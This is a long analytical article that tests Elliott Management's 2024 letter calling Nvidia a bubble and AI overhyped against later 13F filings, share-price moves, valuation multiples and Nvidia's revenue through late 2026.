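# Elliott Management's 2024 letter calling Nvidia a bubble and AI overhyped

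## What the letter said and how Elliott traded on it

Elliott Management is an American hedge fund, a private fund that invests for institutions and wealthy clients and may borrow, bet on falling prices and use options. Paul Singer founded it in 1977, and in 2024 it managed about $70 billion from Florida. It is best known for activist investing, in which it buys a stake in a company and presses the managers to change course. In the summer of 2024, Elliott told its clients in a letter that Nvidia and the other giant technology stocks were in "bubble land" and that AI was "overhyped". The Financial Times obtained a copy and reported on it on 2 August.

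The public knows the letter only through the Financial Times report and the outlets that quoted it, including the trade publication Data Center Dynamics and the London business paper City AM. These outlets all repeat the same few sentences, so they don't independently confirm the report, and any figures or reasoning that Elliott put around those sentences are not public. Nvidia declined to comment on the day, and Hetzner (2024), in *Tech stocks take a pounding as hedge fund Elliott warns AI trades*, wrote that Elliott could not be reached.

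Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI companies train and run their models. It sells them in bulk to Big Tech companies, chiefly Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Their demand raised Nvidia's share price from $14.61 at the end of 2022 to a record close of $135.58 on 18 June 2024, according to S&P Global. At its peak that month, Nvidia had a market value of $3.3 trillion and was briefly the world's most valuable company. By early August it had lost about a fifth of that value, but its share price was still more than double its January level.

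Nvidia's shares were already falling before the letter, having dropped 16% in the preceding month, according to City AM's *Elliott warns Nvidia is in ‘bubble land’ and AI is ‘overhyped’*. Investors also had bad news from Intel on the day of the report. Its shares fell 27% after it suspended its dividend and announced 15,000 job cuts. Nvidia moved roughly in line with the Nasdaq, which was down 2.7%, according to Hetzner.

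Elliott was not the first to doubt AI. A few weeks earlier, the investment bank Goldman Sachs had published a paper that questioned whether AI would raise productivity much. In it, Jim Covello, Goldman's head of global equity research, argued that AI was "exceptionally expensive" and could justify the cost only by solving complex problems, which "it isn't designed to do". Covello objected to the technology's price relative to what it could do, whereas Elliott also doubted that much of it would ever work.

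### Six claims

The quoted sentences come down to six claims that later evidence can bear on.

1. **Nvidia and its very large peers are in a bubble.** A bubble is a price well above what an asset's future profits can justify, held up by the expectation of selling at a higher price. Investors often judge this with the price-earnings ratio: market value divided by a year's profit, either the past year's (trailing) or the coming year's (forward). Elliott's quoted words include no ratio, no fair price and no date.
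2. **The Big Tech buyers will not keep buying GPUs in such volumes.** Elliott said it was "sceptical" that they would. It named no volume and no year.
3. **Many of AI's supposed uses will fail.** They are "never going to be cost-efficient, are never going to actually work right", or they will take too much energy or prove untrustworthy. This is the only claim with a "never" in it. It has no threshold for cost, energy or trust.
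4. **There are "few real uses".** The exceptions Elliott allowed were summarising notes of meetings, generating reports and helping with computer coding. It did not say how many uses would be more than a few.
5. **AI has not delivered the promised rise in productivity.** In the version that Baystreet.ca's *Hedge fund Elliott says AI is 'overhyped', Nvidia stock 'a bubble'* carried, AI had yet to provide "value commensurate with the hype". Elliott set no date by which it should have done so.
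6. **Poor results from Nvidia could burst the bubble.** That would be the event that "breaks the spell". There is no date here either, and no indication of how poor the numbers would have to be.

None of the six claims has a deadline or a number, so a defender of Elliott could keep saying for a very long time that the bubble hasn't burst yet. The "never" claim is even harder to test because Elliott applied it to *many* uses, not all of them. One successful product can't refute it, and no number of failed products can prove it.

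The remarks about real uses and productivity are easier to assess because they are in the present tense and describe August 2024. They could have been accurate then and false two years later, so it seems fair to judge their accuracy at each date separately. The warning about poor results is conditional, so if Nvidia keeps reporting good numbers, nobody will learn whether bad ones would have burst a bubble.

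The claims about AI are separate from the claims about the stock. AI could be enormously useful and Nvidia could still be overpriced, for instance because rivals or its own customers design cheaper chips. That week, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was already telling investors about Amazon's own processors. Conversely, a useless technology can keep a chipmaker's profits high for as long as its buyers believe in it.

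### Why shorting was "suicidal"

Someone who believes a stock is in a bubble might hope to profit by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Elliott told its clients that shorting the giant technology stocks would be "suicidal". Elliott gives no reason in the quoted passages, but a short seller's potential loss is unlimited because there is no cap on how high a share price can rise.

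A short seller borrows a share and sells it, say for $100. If the price doubles, the short seller has to pay $200 for a share to return, losing $100 before borrowing fees. The potential loss is unlimited because the price has no upper limit. The alternative is to buy a put option, which is the right to sell a share at a set price until a set date. If a put with a set price of $100 costs $10 and the share doubles, the owner doesn't use the option and loses $10.

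| Share price at the end | Result of the short sale | Result of the put |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | gain of $50 | gain of $40 |
| $100 | nothing | loss of $10 |
| $200 | loss of $100 | loss of $10 |
| $300 | loss of $200 | loss of $10 |

A short seller can lose money even if the stock eventually falls. The broker who lent the shares demands more collateral as the price rises, and an investor who can't supply it has to buy the shares back while the price is high. Anyone who shorted Nvidia at $14.61 at the end of 2022 and held on until the record close of June 2024 lost about $121 a share, more than eight times what the sale had brought in.

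A put limits how much a sceptic can lose if the share price rises, but it expires, so a sceptic who is early has to keep buying new ones. If the put in the example lasts six months and the bubble takes three years to burst, a sceptic who keeps renewing it at the same cost will have spent $60, and the share will have to fall below $40 for the bet to make a profit.

Singer had lost money both shorting stocks and buying puts before Elliott existed. In Norges Bank Investment Management's *Paul Singer* (2025), an interview with Nicolai Tangen, who heads the Norwegian sovereign wealth fund, he recalled trading speculative stocks with his father and losing money in every way available to them. At one point in the 1974 bear market, he was down 88% on $50,000 of his mother's savings, on shares he had bought with borrowed money.

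### What the filings show

Large US investment managers must disclose their US-listed shares and options every quarter on Form 13F, due within 45 days after the quarter ends. Elliott's filings are the best public way to check whether it acted on its letter.

At the end of March 2024, Elliott owned 5,000 Nvidia shares. Wccftech's *Billion Dollar Fund Dumps NVIDIA, Buys Arm After Warning About A "Bubble"* counts them as 50,000, because Nvidia split each share into ten that June, and values them at $4.5 million out of $16 billion in reported investments. Elliott had sold them all by 30 June, as Streetbeat's *Elliott Investment Management Q2 2024 13F Exited Positions Include 507K Constellation Brands* (2024) noted when the filing came out in mid-August. The sale therefore came at least a month before the press report.

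The stake Elliott sold was about 0.03% of the reported total, so we can learn very little from the sale, despite the headlines. In the same quarter Elliott bought $24.5 million of Arm, a British company whose chip designs go into phones and data centres, so it was hardly leaving the sector. Other hedge funds were both buying and selling Nvidia. Hedgeweek, citing a Financial Times analysis of 23 of them, reported that they cut their Nvidia holdings by about 6% on average, though Renaissance Technologies and Marshall Wace were among the buyers.

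The puts are better evidence. Elliott's filing for 31 December 2024 included puts on 1.45 million Nvidia shares, worth about $195 million. Business Insider broke the story on 18 February 2025 and gave a larger figure, at least $600 million of "downside exposure" to Nvidia. That figure also counts Nvidia's share of Elliott's puts on two index funds, according to Best of AI's summary of the article. The funds are SPY, which tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, and QQQ, which tracks the Nasdaq-100, an index heavy with technology stocks. SmartMoneyDB's *Elliott Investment Management L.P* lists puts covering $4.22 billion of SPY and $1.08 billion of QQQ. For these to account for the other $405 million, Nvidia would have to make up about 7.6% of the two funds combined, which is about right for a company of its size.

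But a put on the whole S&P 500 is mostly not a bet against Nvidia. Elliott's index puts were 27 times as large as its Nvidia puts, and it uses index puts to protect the shares it owns, such as its big stakes in Southwest Airlines and Pinterest. The $195 million in Nvidia puts is a fairer measure of its view of Nvidia.

Even that figure overstates what Elliott spent, because managers report an option at the value of the underlying shares rather than the price they paid for it, as Blarkad's *Elliott Investment Management L.P* explains. If the Nvidia puts cost, say, 5% of the underlying value, Elliott, a firm with $70 billion, risked about $10 million on them. The same convention inflates the total Elliott reported for that date, of which options made up $7.4 billion, or 44.5%.

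SmartMoneyDB's table shows Elliott's position in Nvidia puts essentially unchanged from the quarter before. If that is right, Elliott already held the puts at the end of September 2024, within two months of the press report. That would fit the letter rather well, since puts suit an investor who thinks a stock is in a bubble but also thinks shorting it is suicidal.

Elliott's later positions don't appear to reflect one fixed view of AI. It listed Nvidia puts again in mid-2025, then a bullish position on the Nasdaq-100 at the end of that September. At the end of 2025 it reported $8.0 billion of options, according to 13Radar, but the largest puts in 13Foresight's listing were on consumer-staples and gold-mining funds. The gold-mining puts look like a hedge, because Elliott's largest holding was Triple Flag, a precious-metals company.

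Elliott's bearish positions grew in 2026. Arkolith's *Paul Singer* lists $4.0 billion of puts at the end of March against $197 million of calls (options to buy, which gain when prices rise). Arkolith's *Elliott Investment Management L.P* shows $8.3 billion of puts and only $69 million of calls by the end of June. The largest put position, worth $2.6 billion, covered 3.5 million QQQ shares. HoldingsIntel also shows a new $164 million put on SMH, a fund of semiconductor companies, which is small but targets chipmakers directly.

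Agent402's *Elliott Investment Management 13F holdings* shows that the QQQ position had grown by more than half in the filing for 30 September 2026, to 5.46 million shares. The position was worth $4.04 billion, or 14.1% of the reported total. Agent402 does not separate puts from shares, but the Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網 reported in late November, in *【美股盤前】台指夜盤續殺千點！2金融巨鱷做空它 散戶該瑟瑟發抖？*, that Elliott had added heavily to its Nasdaq-100 puts. It quoted analysts who read this as insurance rather than a bet on a crash. Nvidia is not among the ten largest positions, but the smallest of those was worth $903 million, so Elliott could still hold an Nvidia put of the 2024 size.

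The 13F is limited evidence of how Elliott traded. It contains no short sales, no cash and few foreign holdings, and it describes a single day that is weeks in the past by the time anyone reads it. It also leaves out the terms of the options. In *Michael Burry, of “Big Short” fame, discloses options bets against Nvidia*, Rim makes this point about another famous sceptic's filing. The missing terms are the price paid, the strike price and the expiry date. A one-month put that pays only if Nvidia halves costs next to nothing, while a two-year put at today's price is expensive, but the form lists both as the same number of shares. Nobody outside Elliott can therefore say whether its Nvidia puts made money.

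### From "over its skis" to "fear of getting obliterated"

Singer repeated his criticism of AI in 2025, in the interview with Tangen. He said AI was "way over its skis" in the practical value it brought to users. He called the stock market "just about as risky as I've ever seen", and blamed growing debt, government deficits and investors' belief that somebody would always bail them out. He had softened a little on AI itself, saying, "There are uses and will be additional uses, but it's way exaggerated." That claim is easier to defend than the earlier "few real uses" and "never", but it is also harder to test.

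The next letter to make news went out in October 2026, and this time the Wall Street Journal obtained it. Elliott, which by then managed $80.3 billion, compared the market with the boom before the Great Depression and warned that investors could flip from the fear of missing out to what it called the "fear of getting obliterated". A Chinese article, 金融界's *华尔街800亿美元对冲基金警告：市场或从FOMO骤转FOGO，重大熊市风险升温* (2026), gives the fullest account of the passages on AI. In those passages, Elliott listed three worries: circular investments between the companies that build AI models and those that build the equipment, debt-financed capital spending (money put into long-lived assets such as data centres and chips), and a growing popular movement against AI. Elliott thought one or two blows, such as pressure on the prices of AI products or lower expectations for the building boom, would be enough to cause a shock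 that could match any bear market of recent decades.

Circular financing means that a supplier invests in or lends to its own customers, who then spend the money on its products. The complaint is about where the money for the chips comes from. In 2024 Elliott had said that the technology mostly did not work. The reported passages of the 2026 letter are about debt, pricing and crowded trades, and someone who thinks AI works very well could agree with all of them. This shift seems to me the most interesting change between the two letters, but only excerpts of either are public, so it may partly reflect what the newspapers chose to quote.

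Elliott's caution has held back its returns lately. The fund returned just under 2% in the first nine months of 2026, while the S&P 500 returned nearly 13% with dividends, according to Hedgeweek's *Elliott warns of major market downturn as hedge fund returns lag*. Singer would reject the comparison, because he told Tangen that Elliott does not measure itself against an index: "it's don't lose money, and whatever's left is the rate of return". By that standard the fund's record is remarkable. Insider Monkey's *Billionaire Paul Singer is Staying Away From Nvidia* counts only two losing years between 1977 and 2024. The comparison with short-term US Treasury bills is harder to dismiss, since they are about as safe as any asset and returned roughly 3% over the same nine months.

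Outsiders can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from Elliott's view of AI. In the third quarter the firm lost money on hedges tied to shares, but also on hedges tied to gold, currencies and interest rates, and on the debt of troubled companies. Gains on commodities, arbitrage and credit hedges offset those losses, so the quarter was flat.

Then in October the Nasdaq-100 fell 6.6%. Duprey (2026), in *Billionaire Paul Singer Says Wall Street Faces “Obliteration”*, saw this as an early vindication and suggested that Elliott's hedges may have cushioned it against the fall, though its reported returns stop in September. The fall was narrow, with nine of the S&P 500's eleven sectors rising. Elliott's QQQ position of 30 September would have made about $267 million in October, or a third of one per cent of its assets, if the position consisted entirely of puts, Elliott kept them all, and they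 gained a dollar for every dollar the index fund lost.

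## What the share price shows

### The two trading days after the report

Elliott's letter became public on Friday, 2 August 2024. Nvidia closed that day at $107.27, down 1.8%, and lost another 6.4% on Monday, 5 August. The whole market was falling, so the letter may not explain the drop. Economists use a method called an event study to separate the effect of a company's own news from a market-wide decline.

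They first look at several months of earlier trading to estimate the stock's beta, which measures how strongly it moves with the market. A stock with a beta of 2 tends to fall 2% when the market falls 1%. They then calculate what is left over on the day of the news:

abnormal return = actual return − (beta × market return)

The full version also subtracts a small constant for the stock's usual drift. If the remainder is well outside the stock's normal daily noise, researchers attribute it to the company's own news.

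On 2 August, the day the public learned that Elliott thought Nvidia was in a bubble, the Nasdaq fell 2.4% and Nvidia fell 1.8%. Nvidia should have fallen 2.4% if its beta was 1, or 4.8% if its beta was 2. It did better than expected in both cases, with an abnormal return of 0.6 or 3.0 percentage points.

The evidence from Monday is less clear. The Nasdaq fell 3.4%, which would explain all of Nvidia's drop if its beta was 2 but leave 3.0 points unexplained if it was 1. Over the weekend, The Information had also reported that a design flaw would delay Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, by three months or more. No event study can separate the effect of that news from the effect of Elliott's letter in a single day's fall.

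The market fell for reasons unrelated to Elliott's letter. Friday's US jobs report showed unemployment rising to 4.3%, which made investors fear a recession. The Bank of Japan had also just raised interest rates, so investors who had borrowed cheaply in yen to buy shares elsewhere were selling those shares. Tokyo's Nikkei index fell 12.4% the following Monday.

The letter may still have had a small effect. Nvidia had risen 12.8% on 31 July and fallen 6.7% on 1 August, and nobody could detect a 1% or 2% loss from the letter among swings that large. Elliott's clients also received the letter before the newspapers did, so some of them may have sold earlier.

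### From $2.6 trillion to $5.7 trillion, and most of the way back

| Date | Nvidia's market value | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2024 | $2.6 trillion | The Financial Times reports Elliott's letter |
| 27 January 2025 | $2.9 trillion | Shares fall 17% after DeepSeek's release |
| 9 July 2025 | $4 trillion | First company to reach this value |
| 29 October 2025 | $5 trillion | First company to reach this value |
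| 2 October 2026 | about $5.7 trillion | Record |
| 20 November 2026 | about $3.0 trillion | Shares fall 14% after a report of an accounting inquiry |
| 23 November 2026 | $4.0 trillion | Shares rise 31% when the chief executive returns |
| 4 December 2026 | about $3.35 trillion | Shares fall 7.8% as Nvidia delays a filing |

The market value for 23 November comes from *英伟达市值，单日大增逾9500亿美元，创全球纪录* (2026), by the Chinese financial news service 中新经纬. The article's figures imply about 24.1 billion shares. The values for 20 November and 4 December are that share count multiplied by each day's closing price. The 4 December price of $138.75 is an estimate, calculated from the next session's price in Dow Jones' *Nvidia Shares Extend Losses as Accounts, Huang Future in Focus* (2026).

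The fall in January 2025 erased $589 billion of Nvidia's market value, at the time the largest one-day loss by any company. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had released a model called R1 that performed nearly as well as the best American models, and said the final training run for the underlying model had cost under $6 million. Investors worried that AI companies would need far fewer chips. The Nasdaq fell 3.1% that day, so most of Nvidia's fall went beyond the decline in the wider market.

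Elliott had doubted the demand for GPUs because it thought AI would often cost too much. DeepSeek frightened investors for nearly the opposite reason, by making AI cheaper. The shares fell again that spring, when the US government announced large tariffs. On 4 April 2025 they closed at $94.31, 37% below their January record and 12% below their price on the day of the report. Three months later Nvidia was worth $4 trillion.

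### The swings of autumn 2026

At the start of October 2026, Nvidia had just issued a strong revenue forecast and announced what Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026) called the biggest share buyback in history. Its shares then fell for seven weeks in a row.

Part of the reason was a retreat from AI stocks in general. Investors doubted that AI could earn enough to pay for all the chips and data centres, according to KTBB's *Much of Wall Street rises*, an Associated Press story. They also worried about high interest rates, and about regulation after the Democrats' victories in the November elections. At its lowest, the S&P 500 was just over 11% below its record.

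Nvidia also had a scandal. Its co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted in early November to an affair with a woman whom US officials reportedly suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang has said he did not believe she was a spy. He resigned on 12 November after 33 years in charge, and Bernstein, an investment research firm, halved its price target for the shares, as Almazora (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as shares tumble on succession fears*, reported. AiSeek's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026), an automated news summary, gives a closing price of $166.19 that day. The shares were down only 4.3%, after falling about 14% at one point.

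Five days later, Nvidia reported record results. Quarterly revenue and profit had both doubled in a year, with profit reaching $65.3 billion. But the same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, was investigating the company. On Friday, 20 November, Reuters reported that the SEC was examining possible accounting issues, and the shares closed down 14% at $125.53. The shares had their worst week since the 2008 financial crisis, according to *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* (Ma, 2026).

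The timing of the fall helps to separate its causes. The share price fell roughly $110 from its October record of about $235 by 20 November. About $60 of that fall came before Huang resigned, though the affair was already public for the last few days of that period. The price fell another $8 on the day he resigned, $20 over the following week, and the last $20 on the Friday of the Reuters report. More than half of the fall therefore came before the resignation and the reports of an accounting inquiry, when general doubts about AI stocks were the main news.

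The rebound had much more to do with Huang. On Monday, 23 November, the board unanimously reinstated him with help from President Trump, according to The Bull's *Nvidia Shares Coming Off Record Day, But What Comes Next?* (2026). The shares rose 31.5% to $165.05, their largest percentage gain since 2003, adding $952 billion to the company's value, the largest one-day gain by any company.

The Nasdaq rose 6.5% that day, which leaves 25 points of Nvidia's gain unexplained if its beta was 1. The index is an imperfect benchmark because Nvidia is a large part of it and other companies rose on the same news. Compared with rival chip designers, the rise was also mostly specific to Nvidia. AMD gained 6.9% and Broadcom 3.0%, according to 정 (2026), in *엔비디아 주가 31% 폭등⋯나스닥 6.5%·S&P500 4.7%↑*.

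The same comparison gives a different result for 4 December, when investors were selling the whole industry, although many headlines were about Huang. He had testified to Congress the day before about how Nvidia's chips had reached China, and Nvidia was about to miss the deadline for its quarterly filing. An hour before the close, Nvidia's shares were down 8.1%, but Broadcom was also down 8.1% and AMD 7.8%, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). The story also mentions a report that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was falling behind its internal revenue targets.

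### Good results did not prevent the fall

Elliott had said that poor results from Nvidia could "break the spell". The shares lost nearly half their value, but the results Nvidia reported during the decline were the best in its history, and it forecast still higher revenue for the next quarter. Nvidia has therefore not reported the poor results Elliott described, but the decline shows that investors lost confidence without them.

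Elliott's defenders could reply that the numbers may be worse than they look. In its late-filing notice, Nvidia admitted to "material weaknesses" in its financial controls, meaning flaws serious enough to let a significant error through. *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"* (Bomey, 2026) reported that senior managers had failed to disclose relationships as company policy required, and that staff had not passed earlier complaints up to the right people. The board's audit committee also withdrew its assurance that investors could rely on the auditor's last report on those controls.

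But weak controls do not necessarily mean that Nvidia misstated its profits. MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026) quotes Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, as saying that the notice indicated no misstatement, "which appears to remove the bigger risk". The SEC's inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. Unless the SEC finds that Nvidia overstated its profits, the reported figures are the best available basis for a valuation.

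### How much was profit and how much was the multiple

A company's market value is its yearly profit multiplied by its price-earnings ratio, or "multiple". Profit changes with the business, while the multiple depends largely on what investors expect. Nvidia's profit has grown so quickly that the past year's total is badly out of date. The table below therefore uses four times the net income of the latest quarter Nvidia had reported at each date.

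| | 2 August 2024 | 2 October 2026 | 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value | $2,640 billion | $5,700 billion | $3,350 billion |
| Latest quarter's net income | $14.9 billion | $59.7 billion | $65.3 billion |
| Four times that | $59.5 billion | $239 billion | $261 billion |
| Multiple | 44 | 24 | 13 |

Between August 2024 and October 2026, Nvidia's profit became 4.0 times as large, while the multiple of profit that investors paid fell to 0.54 of its earlier level, so the market value became about 2.2 times as large (4.0 × 0.54). If investors had kept paying 44 times profit, Nvidia would have been worth $10.6 trillion in October 2026. Profit growth accounts for more than the whole rise, and investors paid less for each dollar of profit at the record than when Elliott complained about the price. Bloomberg noted in October that the valuation was near its lowest in several years.

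The share price fell from October to December entirely because the multiple almost halved again, from 24 to 13, while profit rose by 9%. The multiple based on expected profits was even lower. CNBC put it at about 9.3 in late November, compared with about 29 for AMD, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026).

One weakness of this method is that a quarter's profit can include investment gains, and Nvidia owns stakes in many AI companies. Its operating income, which excludes those gains, rose 22% in the latest quarter, but its net income rose only 9%, which suggests that investment gains had inflated the previous quarter's profit. At an assumed tax rate of 16%, they made up about $6 billion of the $59.7 billion. Removing them would raise the October multiple from 24 to about 27 and leave the December one almost unchanged.

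A more serious problem is that chipmakers' profits are cyclical. Customers order heavily for a few years and then stop, so a chipmaker's multiple can be lowest just before its profits collapse. Nvidia's net income fell 55% in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, as demand for gaming chips dropped. If its current profit halved and its share price stayed the same, its multiple would rise from 13 to 26. A multiple of 13 may mean that investors expect a large fall in profit.

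### Two tests for a bubble

A bubble, as defined above, is a price well above what future profits can justify. Nobody can observe that justified value, and estimates of it depend heavily on assumptions, as Bernstein showed when it halved its price target in a day.

In a simple calculation, whether Nvidia was overpriced in August 2024 depends on whether its profit lasts. If Nvidia keeps earning its present $261 billion a year, with no growth, an investor who wants a 10% annual return would value it at $261 billion divided by 0.10, or $2.6 trillion. That is almost exactly its price in August 2024. If profit halves and stays there, the company is worth $1.3 trillion, and the 2024 price was about twice what it should have been. The calculation ignores the two-year wait for that profit, which would lower the 2024 value, and the money Nvidia earned in the meantime, which would raise it.

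The economist Eugene Fama proposed a stricter test, defining a bubble as an irrational rise in prices that implies a *predictable* fall. Many prices rise and then fall, and people remember those cases, but Fama doubted that anyone could identify them beforehand.

Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You tested Fama's view in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019). They found 40 cases between 1926 and 2014 in which a US industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, the shares crashed, falling 40% or more within the next two years. The odds of a crash rose with the size of the run-up, to about 80% for industries that had beaten the market by 150 points.

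Fama was nevertheless right about average returns. Across all 40 cases, the shares then did about as well as the market, because the industries that kept rising made up for the ones that crashed. Even those that crashed rose another 30% on average before peaking about six months after they first met the test. A sceptic who sold all 40 would have avoided many crashes but earned no more than someone who held on.

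The paper's crash rate is for industries, and a single company's shares are more volatile, so the rate doesn't apply directly to Nvidia. It is still a useful guide to what Elliott could have known. By August 2024 Nvidia's share price had risen more than sevenfold in 19 months, so Elliott would have had good grounds to warn that a crash was much likelier than usual. The historical evidence would not have supported a claim that a crash was certain, or that the shares would do worse than the market. Crashes in the paper's data were also more likely after run-ups with certain features, such as heavy issuance of new shares, whereas Nvidia was buying its shares back.

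Nvidia's shares narrowly avoided a crash, by the paper's rule, in the two years after the letter. Their worst fall in that period, in April 2025, was 37%. The fall of about 47% in autumn 2026 clearly qualifies as a crash, but it began 26 months after the letter became public, from more than twice the share price on that day. Even at the bottom, on 20 November 2026, a share cost 17% more than on the day the letter became public, so a put bought in August 2024 with a strike at the market price would have been worthless.

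The best argument that Nvidia was not a bubble in 2024 is that its buyers were betting on enormous growth and got it. They paid a high price, 44 times profit, but profit quadrupled in a little over two years, so the multiple fell even as the share price rose. By contrast, in the technology bubble of 2000, investors paid more than 100 times profit for Cisco, which made networking equipment, and the growth they were paying for came far too late.

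The case that Nvidia was a bubble has become stronger since October. An investor who bought the stock on the day of the report had gained about 29% by 4 December 2026, before dividends, while the S&P 500 had gained more than a third. That is a poor return for such a risky stock during one of the fastest rises in profit any large company has had. It suggests that the 2024 price already reflected most of the good news, though the same comparison in early October would have made Elliott look badly wrong.

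A stronger argument for Elliott is that the bubble may have been in Nvidia's profits. If its customers have been spending more on chips than they can ever earn back, those profits are temporarily inflated, and a share price that looks modest relative to them is still too high. The share price can't show whether this has happened, because it reflects only investors' guesses about how long the spending will last.

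## What company accounts show about demand for Nvidia's chips

Elliott told its clients in 2024 that it doubted Big Tech companies would keep buying Nvidia's GPUs in such large volumes. They have since bought far more. Nvidia's revenue has risen in every quarter since the letter became public and is now more than three times as high as it was then.

| Quarter ended | Total revenue | Data-centre revenue |
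|---|---|---|
| October 2024 (the letter) | $35 billion | $31 billion |
| January 2025 | $39 billion | $36 billion |
| April 2025 | $44 billion | $39 billion |
| July 2025 | $47 billion | $41 billion |
| October 2025 | $57 billion | $51 billion |
| January 2026 | $68 billion | $62 billion |
| April 2026 | $82 billion | $75 billion |
| July 2026 | $96 billion | $89 billion |
| October 2026 | $116 billion | $108 billion |

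The last row rounds the figures Nvidia announced on 17 November, which were $115.8 billion in total revenue and $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the filing. Those companies spent nearly twice as much as all of Nvidia's data-centre customers did in the quarter when Elliott sent its letter.

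These figures are in dollars, but Elliott wrote about volumes. Nvidia doesn't publish how many chips it ships or their average price, as Blackwood (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, so some of the growth comes from more expensive products. But the orders are large in units too. In August 2026, Amazon's cloud business agreed to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs, according to CIO Dive.

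The other $47.5 billion came from smaller cloud companies, governments and ordinary businesses. Sales to this group rose 195% in a year, which implies that sales to the largest cloud companies grew about 71%. *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, had already cited this spread of customers in August to answer talk of a bubble. The spread makes Nvidia less dependent on a few companies' budgets, but it also means that more of its sales go to companies with much less cash than Microsoft.

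Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion, give or take 3%, for the quarter ending in January 2027, including no sales of data-centre processors to China. Analysts had expected $125.1 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). But the quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so the forecast is equivalent to $9.3 billion a week, only 4% more than the $8.9 billion a week of the previous quarter, when sales grew 20%.

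That is probably too gloomy, because Nvidia usually beats its forecasts. In late 2025 it forecast revenue of $65 billion for the January quarter, then reported $68.1 billion. The October 2026 result was 7% above the forecast, and another beat of that size would put weekly growth at about 12%.

### What Big Tech spends, and how much of it reaches Nvidia

The table below gives the approximate capital spending of the four largest buyers. Microsoft's figures are the sum of the quarters in each calendar year and include long-term leases.

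| | 2024 | 2025 | Plan for 2026, as of early that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $83 billion | $130 billion | about $200 billion |
| Microsoft | $76 billion | $118 billion | no calendar-year figure |
| Alphabet | $53 billion | $91 billion | $175–185 billion |
| Meta | $39 billion | $72 billion | $115–135 billion |
| Total | about $250 billion | about $410 billion | |

Most of this money doesn't go to Nvidia. It also pays for land, buildings, power equipment, memory, chips from other suppliers and, at Amazon, warehouses. Nvidia sold about $194 billion of data-centre products in its fiscal year 2026, a period that nearly matches calendar 2025. If half of those sales went to the largest cloud companies, that half equalled about a quarter of what these four spent.

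Nvidia often sells to a server maker, so it can record a sale months before the cloud company records the purchase. A cloud company that rents capacity from a smaller firm may also count the rent as a running cost rather than capital spending, although the smaller firm bought Nvidia chips to provide that capacity.

Nvidia expects its sales to keep growing at a rate the economy could not sustain for long. Kress raised her growth forecast for fiscal 2028 (roughly calendar 2027) from 70% to 75%. Growth of 75% from about $424 billion in fiscal 2027 would bring sales to around $740 billion, or 1.8 times what the four companies together spent on capital projects in 2025.

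Nvidia has made large commitments to suppliers based on that forecast. These rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the October quarter, enough to cover more than three years of production costs at the current rate of about $29 billion a quarter. Nvidia will still owe its suppliers if customers cut their orders. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* reported that memory accounted for most of the recent build-up, and that rivals struggle to get production capacity as a result.

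### Circular financing

In November 2025, Nvidia said it would invest $10 billion in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In return, Anthropic would spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which runs on Nvidia chips, as Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent*, described. The money can travel in a circle:

1. Nvidia pays Anthropic $10 billion and receives shares.
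2. Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing.
3. Microsoft buys more Nvidia chips to provide it.
4. Nvidia records the chip sales as revenue.

Suppose that all of the $10 billion Nvidia invests in Anthropic comes back as chip sales, and that the chips cost Nvidia $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia reports a gross profit of $7.5 billion, although it has paid out $2.5 billion more than it has received. The investment doesn't reduce its profit, because accountants treat the shares as an asset worth $10 billion. Nvidia gains from both the sale and the shares if Anthropic does well, but if Anthropic fails, Nvidia has to write off the shares, and the $10 billion loss is bigger than the profit on the chips.

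Nvidia's $10 billion could cover at most a third of what Anthropic agreed to spend, so Anthropic had to find the rest elsewhere. That looked difficult in 2025 but looks much easier now that Anthropic takes in more than $10 billion a quarter from customers.

Jensen Huang dismissed the complaint at the time, saying that Nvidia had not yet paid out any of the money and that the planned investments were a "tiny percentage" of its revenue. Nvidia's investments have since become a large share of revenue. It spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). That was 20% of its revenue over those months, which was about $294 billion.

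Still, this is an upper limit on the revenue Nvidia could have funded this way, since some of the companies will spend the money on other things. Even without that 20%, Nvidia's sales would have grown enormously. Circular financing can't explain most of the demand, but it could make a downturn worse. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was "double exposed" because, if AI spending falls, it would sell fewer chips and its stakes in AI companies would lose value.

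Nvidia also supports its customers without buying their shares. By October it had guaranteed $118 billion of other companies' obligations, including $105 billion for one data-centre project in Ohio. The project involves OpenAI and the developer SB Energy, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund veteran warns Nvidia's AI financing risks echo dot-com bubble*. The maximum loss on that project would equal about five months of Nvidia's profit. As of July, Nvidia had also promised to buy $36 billion of cloud services, so it rents computing from companies that buy its chips.

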